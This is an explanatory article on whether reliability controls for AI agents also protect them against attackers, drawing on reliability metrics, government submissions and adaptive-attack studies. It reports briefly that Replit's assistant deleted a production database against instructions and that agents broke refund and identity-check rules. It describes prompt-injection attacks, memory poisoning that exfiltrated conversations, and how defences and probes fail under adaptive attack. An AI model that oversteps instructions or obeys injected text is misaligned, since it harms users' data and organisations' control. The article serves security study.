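# Does reliability engineering for AI agents also protect them against attackers?

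## Reliability, safety and security: the terms and the question

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools, such as file access, web browsing or payments. A chatbot's wrong answer has no effect until a person acts on it, but an agent's mistakes directly affect files, accounts and messages. Developers therefore surround agents with reliability controls, which are mechanisms that make them fail less often or less badly. For example, several agents may vote on an answer, or an agent may retry a failed step or go back to a saved checkpoint. Logs record the agent's actions, permissions limit them, and a person may have to approve the riskier ones.

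Most of these ideas are older than AI. Engineers developed them for machines and computer networks, largely to handle worn parts, noise and honest mistakes. An attacker, however, can learn how a control works and then cause whichever failure is most useful. The question is whether controls that help against accidents also help against attackers.

### An agent with a report to upload

In *The Detour Is the Danger*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who asks an agent to upload a report to an outside service. The agent should scan the report for sensitive information, check that the upload is authorised, and then upload it.

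A conventional program would run those steps in an order the programmer had fixed. An agent plans as it goes. The model reads the task, requests a tool, and uses the tool's response to choose the next one. It may also use Skills, which are reusable written procedures for a kind of task, sometimes with scripts attached. A Skill can list "scan the file" as a step, but Ma and colleagues point out that this instruction is not evidence that the agent scanned the file.

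Suppose the scanning service is down. The agent might wait and try again, find another scanner, or stop and report the problem. It might also upload the report unscanned with a different tool. This last option succeeds by the crudest measure, task completion, because the user asked for an upload and got one.

The whole system therefore has to be reliable, not only the model. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) describes a deployed AI system as a combination of data, software, tools, memory, human oversight and links to other systems. In its example, a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure and the language model presents it as current. A technician accepts it and makes the wrong repair, although no single part appears to have broken.

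### Faults, errors and failures

In ordinary speech, people use "failure", "error" and "fault" almost interchangeably. Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues gave each a separate meaning in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004). A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the established or supposed cause of an error.

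If the scanner in the upload example has a bug that makes it skip attachments in one file format, that bug is a fault. It lies dormant until someone submits a file of that kind and the scanner records "clean" for a document it has only partly read. That false record is an error, which a second check may catch before it does any harm. If the agent instead relies on the record and uploads the report, customer data may leave the organisation, and the system has failed. Whether an event counts as an error or a failure depends on where the analyst draws the system's boundary. The false record is a failure of the scanner but only an error within the larger system.

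In these definitions, a service is "correct" when it does what the system is for. This may differ from the written specification, which can itself contain faults. If the specification omits the requirement to scan before uploading, people may recognise the unscanned upload as a failure only after seeing its consequences.

Avižienis and colleagues classify accidents and attacks in one scheme, using eight criteria. These include whether a fault arises during development or use, whether it starts inside or outside the system, whether nature or a person causes it, and whether that person means harm. Eight two-way distinctions give 256 possible combinations, of which they judged 31 likely. The 31 include malicious faults, which people introduce to disrupt or halt a service, read confidential information, or alter the system improperly.

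An external fault can usually do harm only if an internal fault, which the scheme calls a vulnerability, enables it. Avižienis and colleagues note that an intrusion attempt resembles a physical disturbance that gets in through missing shielding. This line of work dates from 1980, but malicious faults did not enter its taxonomy until a 1992 book, as researchers on dependable computing came to accept that accidental faults were just part of their problem.

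Two more terms matter for designs that rely on spare or duplicate parts. A common-cause failure occurs when a single cause, such as a burst of electromagnetic radiation, makes several supposedly separate parts fail together. A part with a Byzantine fault can behave in any way, including deceptively, for instance by giving different results to different users.

Accidents and attacks can be described in the same terms but may need different remedies. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) illustrate this in *AI Safety vs. AI Security* with an example from communications. Alice sends Bob a message *m* over a noisy line with a checksum, *S* = CRC(*m*), a short value that anyone can compute from the message. Bob receives *m′*, computes CRC(*m′*) and compares it with *S*. If noise has corrupted the message, the two values will very probably differ. But someone who deliberately changes the message can also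 replace the checksum with one computed from the new text, so the values will match. To defend against this, Alice can use a message authentication code, *S* = MAC(*m*, *k*), which depends on a secret key *k* that only she and Bob hold.

In both designs, Bob compares values to detect an altered message. The designs differ in whether an attacker can produce the value that Bob's check accepts. A checksum works well against noise but doesn't protect against a forger, and testing on noisy lines would never reveal this weakness.

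### What the three main words mean

Reliability means consistently doing what is intended under ordinary variation and accidental faults. Avižienis and colleagues define it more briefly as "continuity of correct service". Pan and colleagues require an intended function, a stated period, stated operating conditions and clear evidence. They would include expected adversarial conditions in that statement, whereas Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, limit reliability to natural variation and incidental faults, excluding attacks. If the stated conditions cover every relevant attacker, a reliable agent is secure by definition, whereas the narrower definition leaves open whether making an agent reliable also protects it against attackers.

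A system can be reliable without finishing its task. Pan and colleagues count it as a success when a system detects that its reasoning lacks support and either abstains or passes the matter to a person. Ma and colleagues likewise treat stopping the upload as the correct result if no safe route remains. An evaluation that scores only completed tasks would penalise the system in both cases.

Safety means keeping the harm from failures within acceptable bounds, whatever the failure rate. An agent that halts whenever the scanner is slow is unreliable, but it leaks nothing. An agent that promptly uploads every report without scanning it is unsafe, even though it behaves consistently. Industrial plants and vehicles have dedicated safety mechanisms that detect a fault and bring the equipment to a safer state.

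Security means keeping a system's protections working against someone trying to defeat them. Specialists usually divide it into confidentiality (no unauthorised disclosure), integrity (no unauthorised alteration) and availability (service for those entitled to it). Some define the field more broadly to include accidents. Ross Anderson's textbook chapter *What Is Security Engineering?* defines it as building systems that stay dependable in the face of "malice, error, or mischance".

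An influential distinction between AI safety and AI security dates from May 2024, when much of the argument concerned chatbots and the remit of the new government AI safety institutes. In *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024) described safety as preventing harm that a system might do to the world, and security as protecting the system from malicious outsiders. They found that the safety and security communities worked largely apart. A US National Science Foundation safety programme expressly excluded research on defending systems against adversaries, which the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, funded separately. One of Meta's 2023 technical reports on its Llama models used the word "safety" 299 times and "security" five times, and none of those five uses concerned AI security problems.

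Older industries had already found that attention to safety does not guarantee attention to security. Qi and colleagues give the example of medical devices. Manufacturers worked under a framework for managing safety risks, but the US Food and Drug Administration still had to issue guidance in 2014 to make sure that they considered cybersecurity. Chinese and Russian each have a single word for both ideas, which can also obscure the difference.

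In the same paper, Qi and colleagues caution security researchers against dismissing safety measures because attackers can get past them. Some critics had called the safety training and content filters of the chatbots of the time worthless for this reason. Qi and colleagues argue that these measures did reduce accidental harm, and that a fair assessment would judge them separately against accidents and against adversaries. A reliability control that fails under attack may likewise be well worth having, provided that nobody counts it as a defence.

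Usage has not settled since. Lin and colleagues use "safety" for unintended harm and "security" for deliberate attack. *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues, 2025), from the chipmaker NVIDIA and the security company Lakera, uses "safety" for both accidental and adversarial harm and treats security as one part of it. One argument for this broader definition is that a person whose data leaks suffers the same loss whether the cause was an accident or an attack. But a reader who learns that an agent passed a "safety" test then cannot tell from the word whether the test included attacks.

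### Threat models and prompt injection

No system is secure against every attacker, so a claim of security means little without a threat model. A threat model states what an attacker can see and change, and what the attacker wants.

Ma and colleagues use a narrow threat model for the upload agent. The attacker can make a protective service, such as the scanner, fail for a limited time, but cannot alter the user's instructions, the Skills, the tool descriptions or the trusted records of completed checks, and cannot call the upload tool directly. Nobody tells the agent to skip the scan, so the attack succeeds only if the agent uploads without it during what looks like an ordinary outage.

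In a prompt injection attack, the attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads, and the agent follows them. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) attributes this weakness to the fact that language models receive trusted instructions and untrusted data as a single stream of tokens, the small units into which a model divides text. The paper discusses a real case in which instructions from an untrusted document or website entered the lasting "memories" of the ChatGPT app for macOS. From then on, the app sent the user's conversations to a server that the attacker controlled.

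A defence may work against one of these attackers but not the other. A filter that looks for suspicious instructions will not catch an attacker who only makes a scanner unavailable, and a scanner that never goes down does not stop an agent from obeying an instruction planted in the report.

Attackers also revise their attacks in response to the defences they face. These adaptive attacks are why reliability engineers and security researchers weigh evidence so differently. Accidental faults, once identified, tend to occur at fairly stable rates, which engineers can estimate from past data. Qi and colleagues observe that, among security researchers, a single successful adaptive attack is often enough to discredit a defence.

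### One power cut, two designs

Google's handbook *Building Secure and Reliable Systems* (2020) uses an electronic door lock to show how one fault can call for opposite designs. If the power fails, people inside may need the lock to open so they can get out, but it may need to stay locked because an intruder cut the power. *Fail Safe vs. Fail Secure Electronic Locksets* (2020), from the US National Institutes of Health, describes both types of lock. A "fail secure" lock without power stays locked on its secure side. This reduces the conflict a little, since a door that keeps people out need not also keep people in.

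When a software control fails, it can either let actions through (fail-open) or block them (fail-closed). Google gives the example of an access-control list, the record of who may use what, that does not load. A system optimised for reliability defaults to "allow all" and keeps serving, while one optimised for security defaults to "deny all". Google's handbook calls these principles "clearly at odds". It advises organisations to decide first on the minimum security they will never give up, and then to make the security services themselves reliable. For instance, a network that drops low-priority traffic under load may need to give security traffic special treatment so that it still gets through.

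Failing closed gives attackers a way to cause an outage. Google therefore prefers servers that detect their own problems to servers that shut down on an outside signal, which an attacker might fake to take down a whole fleet.

The upload agent faces a version of this choice whenever the scanner is unavailable. An attacker who disables the scanner can make the report leak if the agent fails open, or stop the organisation's work if it fails closed. A door lock that opens in a fire protects people but weakens security, whereas an agent that stops when it cannot scan is usually both safer and more secure, though less work gets done. Whether safety and security conflict therefore depends on the system and on which harm matters most.

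### Three possible answers

The preface to Google's handbook includes the question "Can a system ever truly be considered reliable if it isn't fundamentally secure?" and its converse, whether a system can be considered secure if it isn't reliable. For AI agents, the published work supports three different answers.

One argument is that unreliability is a security problem, because if small disturbances can disrupt an agent, an attacker can exploit that. Rabanser and colleagues treat prompt injection and sensitivity to changes in input as parts of the same robustness problem.

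Another view is that security needs enforcement that assumes an attacker. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes doing this by treating the model as untrusted and placing a reference monitor outside it. A reference monitor is a component that checks every action against a policy before it happens.

The remaining answer is that it depends on the case, and a measure taken for either reliability or security may reinforce the other, depend on it, conflict with it or leave it unaffected.

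These positions partly overlap. A reference monitor that blocks an unscanned upload does so whether an attacker or a model error caused it, so it is also a reliability control. In practice, the positions differ on how much protection against attackers to expect from a control that already works well against accidents. On the first view, the control's owner can expect some. On the second, the owner should assume none until something outside the model enforces the rule. On the third, the owner can't tell without examining that particular control against a particular attacker.

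## How agent reliability is measured, and the case that it is a security matter

The most detailed evidence for treating unreliability as a security problem comes from a group at Princeton University. At the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Rabanser and colleagues presented a way to measure agents' reliability and applied it to 15 models. Four of the six researchers had already told the US government that reliability failures threaten security even when nobody is attacking.

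### Four dimensions and twelve metrics

Most benchmarks report accuracy, the share of tasks an agent completes correctly in a single run. Accuracy does not distinguish an agent that always fails the same tenth of its tasks from one that fails a different tenth each time. It also counts a badly formatted answer and a deleted database as one failure each. Rabanser and colleagues cite a case in which Replit's coding assistant deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it.

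Engineers traditionally express reliability as the probability that a system will work without failure under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues argue that this does not yet fit agents, because nobody can list in advance the web pages, tools and instructions an agent will meet. They looked for concerns that recur in aviation, nuclear power, carmaking and process control, and turned them into twelve metrics, each scored from 0 to 1, where higher is better.

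| Dimension | Question | Metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent behave the same way when it repeats a task? | Outcome, types of action, order of actions, resources used |
| Robustness | Does it still succeed when conditions change? | Technical faults, altered data formats and tool interfaces, reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Does its stated confidence match its results? | Calibration, discrimination, Brier score |
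| Safety | How often does it break rules, and how badly? | Compliance, harm severity |

To measure outcome consistency, the researchers run a task several times and take *p*, the share of runs that succeed. The score for the task is

*C* = (2*p* − 1)²

and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. An agent that solves a task in four of five runs has *p* = 0.8, so *C* = 0.6² = 0.36. Three successes in five give only 0.04. Five successes give 1, but so do five failures, because the metric captures agreement between runs and not correctness.

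Fault robustness compares accuracy with and without injected technical faults:

*R* = min(accuracy with faults / normal accuracy, 1)

An agent that solves 60% of tasks normally and 54% when tools malfunction scores 0.9, the second rate divided by the first. The metrics for altered formats and reworded instructions use the same ratio. A weak agent can therefore score 1 on all three if the disturbances make it no worse.

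To measure predictability, the agent is asked to rate its confidence in each answer after finishing. Calibration is high if, for example, answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Discrimination is the probability that a task the agent solved received a higher confidence rating than one it failed, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination.

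The safety score combines compliance, the share of tasks in which the agent breaks no rule, with a harm score. The harm score is 1 minus the average severity of the violations, counting only tasks that contain one and taking the worst violation in each. A low-severity violation counts as 0.25, a medium one as 0.5 and a high one as 1. Then

safety = 1 − (1 − compliance) × (1 − harm score)

Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's online dashboard, gives OpenAI's GPT-5.5 a compliance score of 0.96 and a harm score of 0.45. Its safety score is therefore 1 − (1 − 0.96) × (1 − 0.45), or about 0.98.

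The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out because averaging would hide rare disasters. But the safety score is also an average, so it has the same weakness. An agent that does something catastrophic in one task out of a hundred, and is otherwise faultless, scores 0.99 on safety.

### The experiment

Rabanser and colleagues used two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA's questions require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning, and the study used the 165 questions in the validation set. In τ-bench, an agent serves simulated airline customers and can change their bookings or issue refunds. The study used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because Cuadron and colleagues had found errors in the other 24.

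OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released the 15 models between early 2024 and mid-2026. The researchers ran each model on every task five times. They turned off deliberate randomness where the models allowed it, but results can still vary because of small numerical differences in how servers process requests. They used GPT-4o to write five rewordings of each task, with the typos and abbreviations of ordinary users, and to judge from the transcripts whether agents had broken any rules. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that a language model acting as judge has its own reliability problems.

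They also injected faults, such as timeouts and server errors, into 20% of tool calls, but that figure overstates how hard the test was. According to the published pseudocode, the test software retries a faulty call up to three times before the agent sees an error, and the retries succeed with probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70%. All three fail with probability 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.105, so the agent sees a fault in only about 2% of calls. An agent that makes 20 calls would see at least one fault about a third of the time.

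While auditing the setup, the researchers found that agents could get GAIA's answers from an accessible file or from websites that hosted copies. The researchers closed these routes for the final version.

### What the experiment found

Across 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability improved only slightly. Reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. On the Princeton University dashboard, which averages the two benchmarks, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0% and reliability from 0.69 to 0.87. The reliability score is an average of scores that measure different things, not a success rate, and it depends on the task. GPT-5.5 scores 0.79 on one benchmark and 0.89 on the other, according to Princeton's *Agent* page for the model.

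Agents coped better with technical faults than with reworded instructions. Twelve of the 15 agents scored at least 0.95 for robustness to faults, but only two scored that high for robustness to rewording, where scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.96. Rabanser and colleagues find this counterintuitive, but the fault test was mild, which may explain part of the difference.

Recent models also estimate their overall success rate better than older ones, but many still cannot identify which tasks they failed. The most accurate agent on the dashboard has a discrimination score of 0.54, close to guessing. The newest models break rules less often, though wrong charges and refunds remain the most common violation on τ-bench.

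One objection is that reliability will improve on its own as models improve, since an agent that is always right is also always consistent. Rabanser and colleagues reply that this holds only at perfect accuracy, which no model has reached on realistic tasks. On their dashboard, the four most accurate agents also have the four highest scores for outcome consistency, which partly supports the objection. But the fifth-highest score, 0.80, belongs to the least accurate agent, which fails most of its tasks and tends to fail the same ones every time.

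In late November 2026 the dashboard still listed the same 15 agents, none newer than GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Gemini 3.5 Flash. More recent evidence suggests the inconsistency persists. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (October 2026) repeated 50 tasks and found that results varied between runs on 18% of them for GPT-Sol and 46% for Sonnet. Improvements and deteriorations largely cancelled out, so the average score across all tasks hardly changed and did not reveal the variation.

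### The case put to the US government

In January 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), asked for evidence on the security of AI agents. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) covered attacks such as prompt injection, and backdoors planted in a model. It also covered the risk that an uncompromised model might itself threaten confidentiality, availability or integrity, for example by exploiting loopholes in its instructions or pursuing the wrong objectives.

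Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) argues that ordinary unreliability is also a security matter. Behaving differently from one run to the next is enough to make an agent a threat, even if it isn't pursuing a wrong objective.

The argument is strongest where an organisation relies on an agent to enforce its rules, for example by checking a caller's identity or refusing a refund. Suppose an airline's agent approves a refund in three of five identical cases and denies it in the other two. Whichever answer is correct, the airline cannot count on the agent to enforce its refund policy. No security team would accept an access-control list that worked only on some days, even if nobody had yet tried to exploit it.

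An agent with poor discrimination cannot tell which cases are doubtful, so it cannot reliably pass them to a person. The harm from a failure also has no reliable limit. Most failures are trivial, but a few are irreversible, such as deleting a database or making an unauthorised purchase. An organisation may therefore face an irreversible failure that it did not foresee and the agent did not flag. A successful test offers limited reassurance, because the next run may go differently. Switching to a more accurate model may introduce new failures.

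The Princeton University submission notes that aviation and nuclear engineers treat internal failures as seriously as external threats, whereas NIST's existing security frameworks deal mainly with adversaries. It recommends repeated testing, minimum scores before deployment, fresh tests at regular intervals, incident reporting and ways to undo an agent's actions. It treats human review as a safeguard that lets people use less reliable agents. It suggests that agents working autonomously in critical infrastructure will probably need to be 99.9% to 99.999% reliable, and in March 2026 it judged that none came close.

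Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026), in *Securing AI Agent Systems*, count more than 80 substantive comments to CAISI. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body of the leading AI developers, also calls for work on reliability in high-stakes domains in its *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026), but lists it separately from resistance to prompt injection. NIST's overview of the comments, published in May as *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026), reports wide agreement that agents bring new security threats and that established cybersecurity practices will need adapting. Its abstract does not mention reliability.

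*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) adopts these metrics for testing agents and requires testers to set the minimum result for approval before the runs begin. It keeps the scores separate, so a high score for consistency cannot make up for broken rules.

### How far the case reaches

Whether accidental failures count as security failures depends partly on the definition of security. When an agent deletes a database by mistake, there is no attacker, but data is lost and a service may be down. CAISI's request included such threats even from uncompromised models, so the submission could reasonably include them too.

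The evidence that agents enforce rules inconsistently is weaker than the evidence that they behave inconsistently in general. The refund case is only an illustration, and most of the consistency data concern whether agents completed benchmark tasks, not whether they applied a rule evenly. The submission also relied on an early version of the study, which covered 14 models and had a mistake in its formula for outcome consistency. A task scored zero unless every attempt had the same result, so four successes in five counted the same as three. With the mistake corrected, agents look more consistent than they did in March, but the dashboard's scores, from 0.55 to 0.87, still show plenty of inconsistency. The τ-bench results are more direct evidence, because agents in those tests broke explicit payment rules without anyone attacking them.

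In another of the paper's examples, an airline agent skips its identity check because the caller has volunteered a booking reference. The caller is the real customer, so no harm results, but someone who guessed a reference could get in the same way. Avižienis and colleagues would call the skipped check a vulnerability. Making the agent perform the check every time would prevent both honest mistakes and that attack.

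An agent can score well on these metrics and still be insecure, however. One that accepts a booking reference as proof of identity from every caller could score a perfect 1 for outcome consistency, but it would also accept an impostor with a booking reference every time. The compliance metric would catch the problem only if the testers had listed the identity check among the rules. Fault robustness is based on task completion, so the upload agent described by Ma and colleagues would lose no points for sending the report unscanned during an outage.

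The experiment also did not test agents against attackers. The faults were random, and the reworded prompts imitated well-meaning users. One τ-bench rule covers customers who pressure an agent with emotional appeals or false claims of authority, but the study was not designed to defeat the agents. Rabanser and colleagues expect prompt injection to affect all four of their dimensions, but leave the question to future work. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of agent metrics, lists adversarial robustness separately from robustness to faults, changed environments and reworded prompts.

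Reliability and resistance to attack may follow different patterns. The three providers' models cluster together on reliability. In contrast, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which attack success ranged from 0.5% to 8.5% across 13 models and depended more on model family and training than on capability. The two studies used different tests and sets of models, so they cannot establish how closely the two properties are related, but a buyer could not safely use a reliability ranking as a security ranking.

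Rabanser and colleagues themselves warn against relying on the scores. Developers could raise them without fixing the underlying causes of failure, and an agent could be consistent, robust and well calibrated while pursuing goals its user never intended. They describe reliability evaluation as necessary but not sufficient for deployment. The submission to CAISI likewise calls for reliability testing in addition to adversarial security testing.

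## How failure rates change when an attacker chooses the conditions

The Princeton researchers injected faults at random, and a failure rate measured that way is an average. If *w* is how often each condition arises and *f* is how often the agent fails under it, then

average failure rate = *w*₁*f*₁ + *w*₂*f*₂ + …

An attacker who controls the conditions looks for the largest *f* and creates that condition every time, so the weights no longer matter.

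Suppose the scanner in the upload example is down 1% of the time. The agent scans every report when the scanner is working and uploads reports unscanned when it isn't. In ordinary use, 1% of reports go out unscanned. An attacker who can take the scanner down can get an unscanned upload every time, without changing the agent.

An agent's failure rate under its worst condition is at least as high as its average failure rate, and can be much higher. If two agents each fail 0.1% of the time over 1,000 equally likely conditions, one might fail once in a thousand runs under every condition, while the other always fails under one condition and never under the others. The second agent is a much easier target because an attacker can choose the condition that makes it fail. The average also leaves out any conditions the testers didn't include, however badly the agent handles them.

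This also affects which repairs come first. Engineers who want to lower the average failure rate quickly sensibly start with the most common failures and leave the rare ones until last. But how rare a condition is in normal use doesn't matter to an attacker who can cause it. An attacker who can't interfere with the scanner has to wait for an outage.

### What repeated attempts add

Attackers can also try more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, all *n* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

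1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each attempt independently has a *p* = 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes *n* = 100 attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). The attacker needs 69 attempts for a better-than-even chance and 299 for a 95% chance. Cutting *p* to 0.1% lowers the chance of success in 100 attempts to below 10%, but an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts again has a 63% chance. To keep the chance below 5% for an attacker with 200 attempts, a developer would need to reduce *p* to about one in 3,900.

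How much this matters depends on how easily the attacker can repeat an attempt. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its Claude Fable 5.1 model gives the example of an email with hidden instructions that an attacker sends to a thousand inboxes. Each agent that summarises one of those inboxes gives the attacker another chance, with almost no extra effort. With *p* = 1%, the attacker would compromise ten of the thousand agents on average. In other settings, repeated attempts make detection more likely. A service that locks an account after five failures limits *n* to five and, at the same *p*, the chance of at least one success to about 5%.

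Independence means that the outcome of one attempt reveals nothing about the next, but in practice it often does. If an agent responds identically to identical input, sending the same text 100 times is no better than sending it once. High outcome consistency therefore protects against blind repetition, but it also makes a successful attack repeatable. The formula also overstates the danger when only some tasks are vulnerable, because further attempts on the others are wasted.

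Adaptation has the opposite effect. An attacker who learns from each failure has a better chance next time, so *p* rises. Suppose *p* starts at 1% and gains one percentage point with every attempt. The chance of at least one success in ten attempts is then 43%, compared with just under 10% if *p* stays at 1%.

### How a small error rate puts an error nearby

The strongest formal link between accidental and adversarial failures comes from research on image classifiers. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) compared two ways of making a classifier mislabel a picture. One adds random noise, and the other searches for a small change that causes the error. A picture altered in the second way is called an adversarial example.

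To a classifier, an image is a long list of numbers. Gaussian noise of scale *s* shifts each number by a random amount drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation *s*. Let *m* be the share of noisy copies of an image that the classifier gets wrong. If *m* is below one half, then

median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error ≤ −*s* × Φ⁻¹(*m*)

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse normal function, so Φ⁻¹(*m*) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share *m* of the area to its left. For *m* = 1% that point is −2.33, so with *s* = 0.1 the bound is about 0.23. Distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

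A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, so the typical length of the noise is *s* times the square root of 150,528, or about 39. Random changes of that length cause an error only once in 100 tries. Yet for at least half of the noisy copies, some further change of length 0.23 or less, more than 160 times shorter than the noise, would cause an error. Ford and colleagues give an example with smaller images of 3,072 numbers, where the noise has a length of 5.54 and the ratio is just over 20. The ratio grows with the size of the image because the noise gets longer while the bound on the further change stays the same.

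An attacker can cause an error with a smaller change than random noise because noise spreads its length over every direction at once, typically moving the image by only about 0.1 in any one direction. If the errors all lie beyond a flat boundary, only movement towards that boundary matters, and noise crosses it 1% of the time when the image is 0.23 away. An attacker can put the whole change into that direction, so a change of length 0.23 is enough to reach the boundary. A flat boundary is the best case for the defender, since no other arrangement of errors with the same error rate under noise gives a larger median distance to the nearest error.

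Greater reliability helps little here. If the error rate in noise falls from one in 100 to one in a million, the bound only about doubles, to 0.48.

The theorem holds for any classifier, but only for images that already contain noise. It shows that a nearby error exists, not that an attacker can find it. For clean images, Ford and colleagues ran experiments to search for the nearest errors of several neural networks, and mostly found them at about the distance expected if the boundary were flat.

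In tests on image classifiers, training on noisy images moderately increased resistance to adversarial examples, and training on adversarial examples reduced errors in noise. But adversarial training did not help with every kind of disturbance. On images with severely altered contrast, an adversarially trained classifier was 55% accurate, compared with 85% for an ordinary one. One model for recognising handwritten digits resisted small adversarial changes but was no better at handling noise.

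Several published defences that other researchers had already broken also failed to improve performance on noisy inputs. Ford and colleagues therefore recommend noise tests as an easy check on any claimed defence. Failing such a test is a reason to doubt the defence, though passing it does not establish security.

These results are from 2019 and concern images. Words do not vary by small amounts along a scale, so the figure of 0.23 has no direct equivalent for an email or a web page. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) notes that small changes in wording can change a language model's behaviour in large and unpredictable ways. Automated methods that reliably break image classifiers work less well on text, where skilled people often do better. The paper also concludes that only one kind of adversarial training gave meaningful protection in the research on images.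 That kind generates new attacks throughout training, but it protects only against the range of attacks used.

### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Nasr and colleagues, including researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, retested 12 published defences for language models in October 2025. Some were meant to stop prompt injection, and others to stop jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get a model to break its developer's rules. Most of the original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero, but they had generally used fixed sets of known attacks or automated methods not designed for the defence being tested.

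Some of the adaptive attackers were automated, and more than 500 people took part in an online competition.

| Kind of defence | How it is meant to work | Success of automated adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Extra instructions stress the user's task or forbid harmful behaviour | Above 95% |
| Training | The model learns from examples of attacks | 96% to 100% |
| Filtering | A separate detector screens what enters or leaves the model | 71% for one detector, above 90% for the other three |
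| Secret knowledge | A hidden test reveals whether outside text has redirected the model | 76% to 95% for one defence; the other failed in every trial |

Two of the prompting defences had let through as few as 1% of a benchmark's fixed attacks. One of the trained models had a reported attack success rate of 2%, which rose to 96% under adaptive attack.

MELON, a secret-knowledge defence, resembles a reliability control because it runs the agent twice and compares the results. The second run replaces the user's request with a harmless summarising task. If the agent still makes the same tool calls, something in the material it read must have prompted them. The comparison depends on the attacker not anticipating the second run. Automated attacks succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker knew nothing about the design, and 95% of the time when the attacker knew it fully. Security researchers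 normally assume that attackers know how a defence works, so 95% is the relevant figure.

Nasr and colleagues also got past combinations of detectors, though they still consider filters useful for stopping unsophisticated attacks. In one subset of the tests, the automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them. The gap is partly due to the number of people trying, but a public service may also face many attackers.

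These rates do not predict how often attacks will succeed in ordinary use. The researchers gave their attackers ample computing power, chose the method they thought most likely to work against each defence, and in the filter tests let the automated attacker see the detector's confidence score. They also used different benchmarks for different defences, so the rates are not a ranking of the defences. The study does establish that near-zero attack success rates in tests with fixed attacks were poor evidence of security. Nasr and colleagues add that even when a strong attack fails, the experiment does not prove the defence robust.

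### Injection rates by number of attempts

Some developers now show how prompt-injection success grows with repeated attempts in their system cards, the reports they publish with new models. Anthropic published the figures below in September 2026, using a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan with 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks from public competitions. The last column gives the result of applying the repeated-attempt formula to the one-attempt rate.

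| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts | 15 attempts, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% | 5.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% | 8.6% |

Among the other developers' models, the most robust reached 9.2% at 15 attempts, and most were between 24% and 53%. The measured rates for the Claude models are slightly lower than the rates calculated from the formula, as expected if some scenarios are harder to attack than others.

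The difference is much larger in figures that VentureBeat reported from the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts was 78.6%. If the attempts had been independent, at least one success would have been almost certain. In a constrained coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded.

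Gray Swan's benchmark uses fixed attacks. Anthropic leaves out models that the competitors had targeted, because attacks tailored to a model usually work better against it. To get closer to an adaptive attacker, Gray Swan also trains an automated attacker on 40 coding scenarios and gives it 200 attempts at each. In 2026 Gray Swan built a stronger version, with longer training and more varied attacks. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded and, in brackets, the number of scenarios with at least one success. All the models had extended reasoning on. The "probes" are detectors that inspect a tool's output before the model acts on it.

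| Model | Earlier attacker | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.3% (31) | 56.9% (38) | 12.8% (36) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.7% (31) | 86.9% (40) | 34.1% (39) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.7% (27) | 90.9% (40) | 18.2% (40) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% (7) | 19.5% (36) | 15.8% (35) |

With the same models and scenarios, a different attacker raised the attack success rate against Opus 5 from under 3% to over 90%. Opus 5 also fell from second best of the four models to worst.

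The measured benefit of the probes depends on whether we count successful attempts or scenarios in which the attacker succeeds at least once. Against the stronger attacker, the probes cut the share of successful attempts on Fable 5.1 by more than three quarters. But the attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 scenarios, compared with 38 without the probes. The probes would therefore help an organisation a great deal against a single attempt, but very little if it allowed 200.

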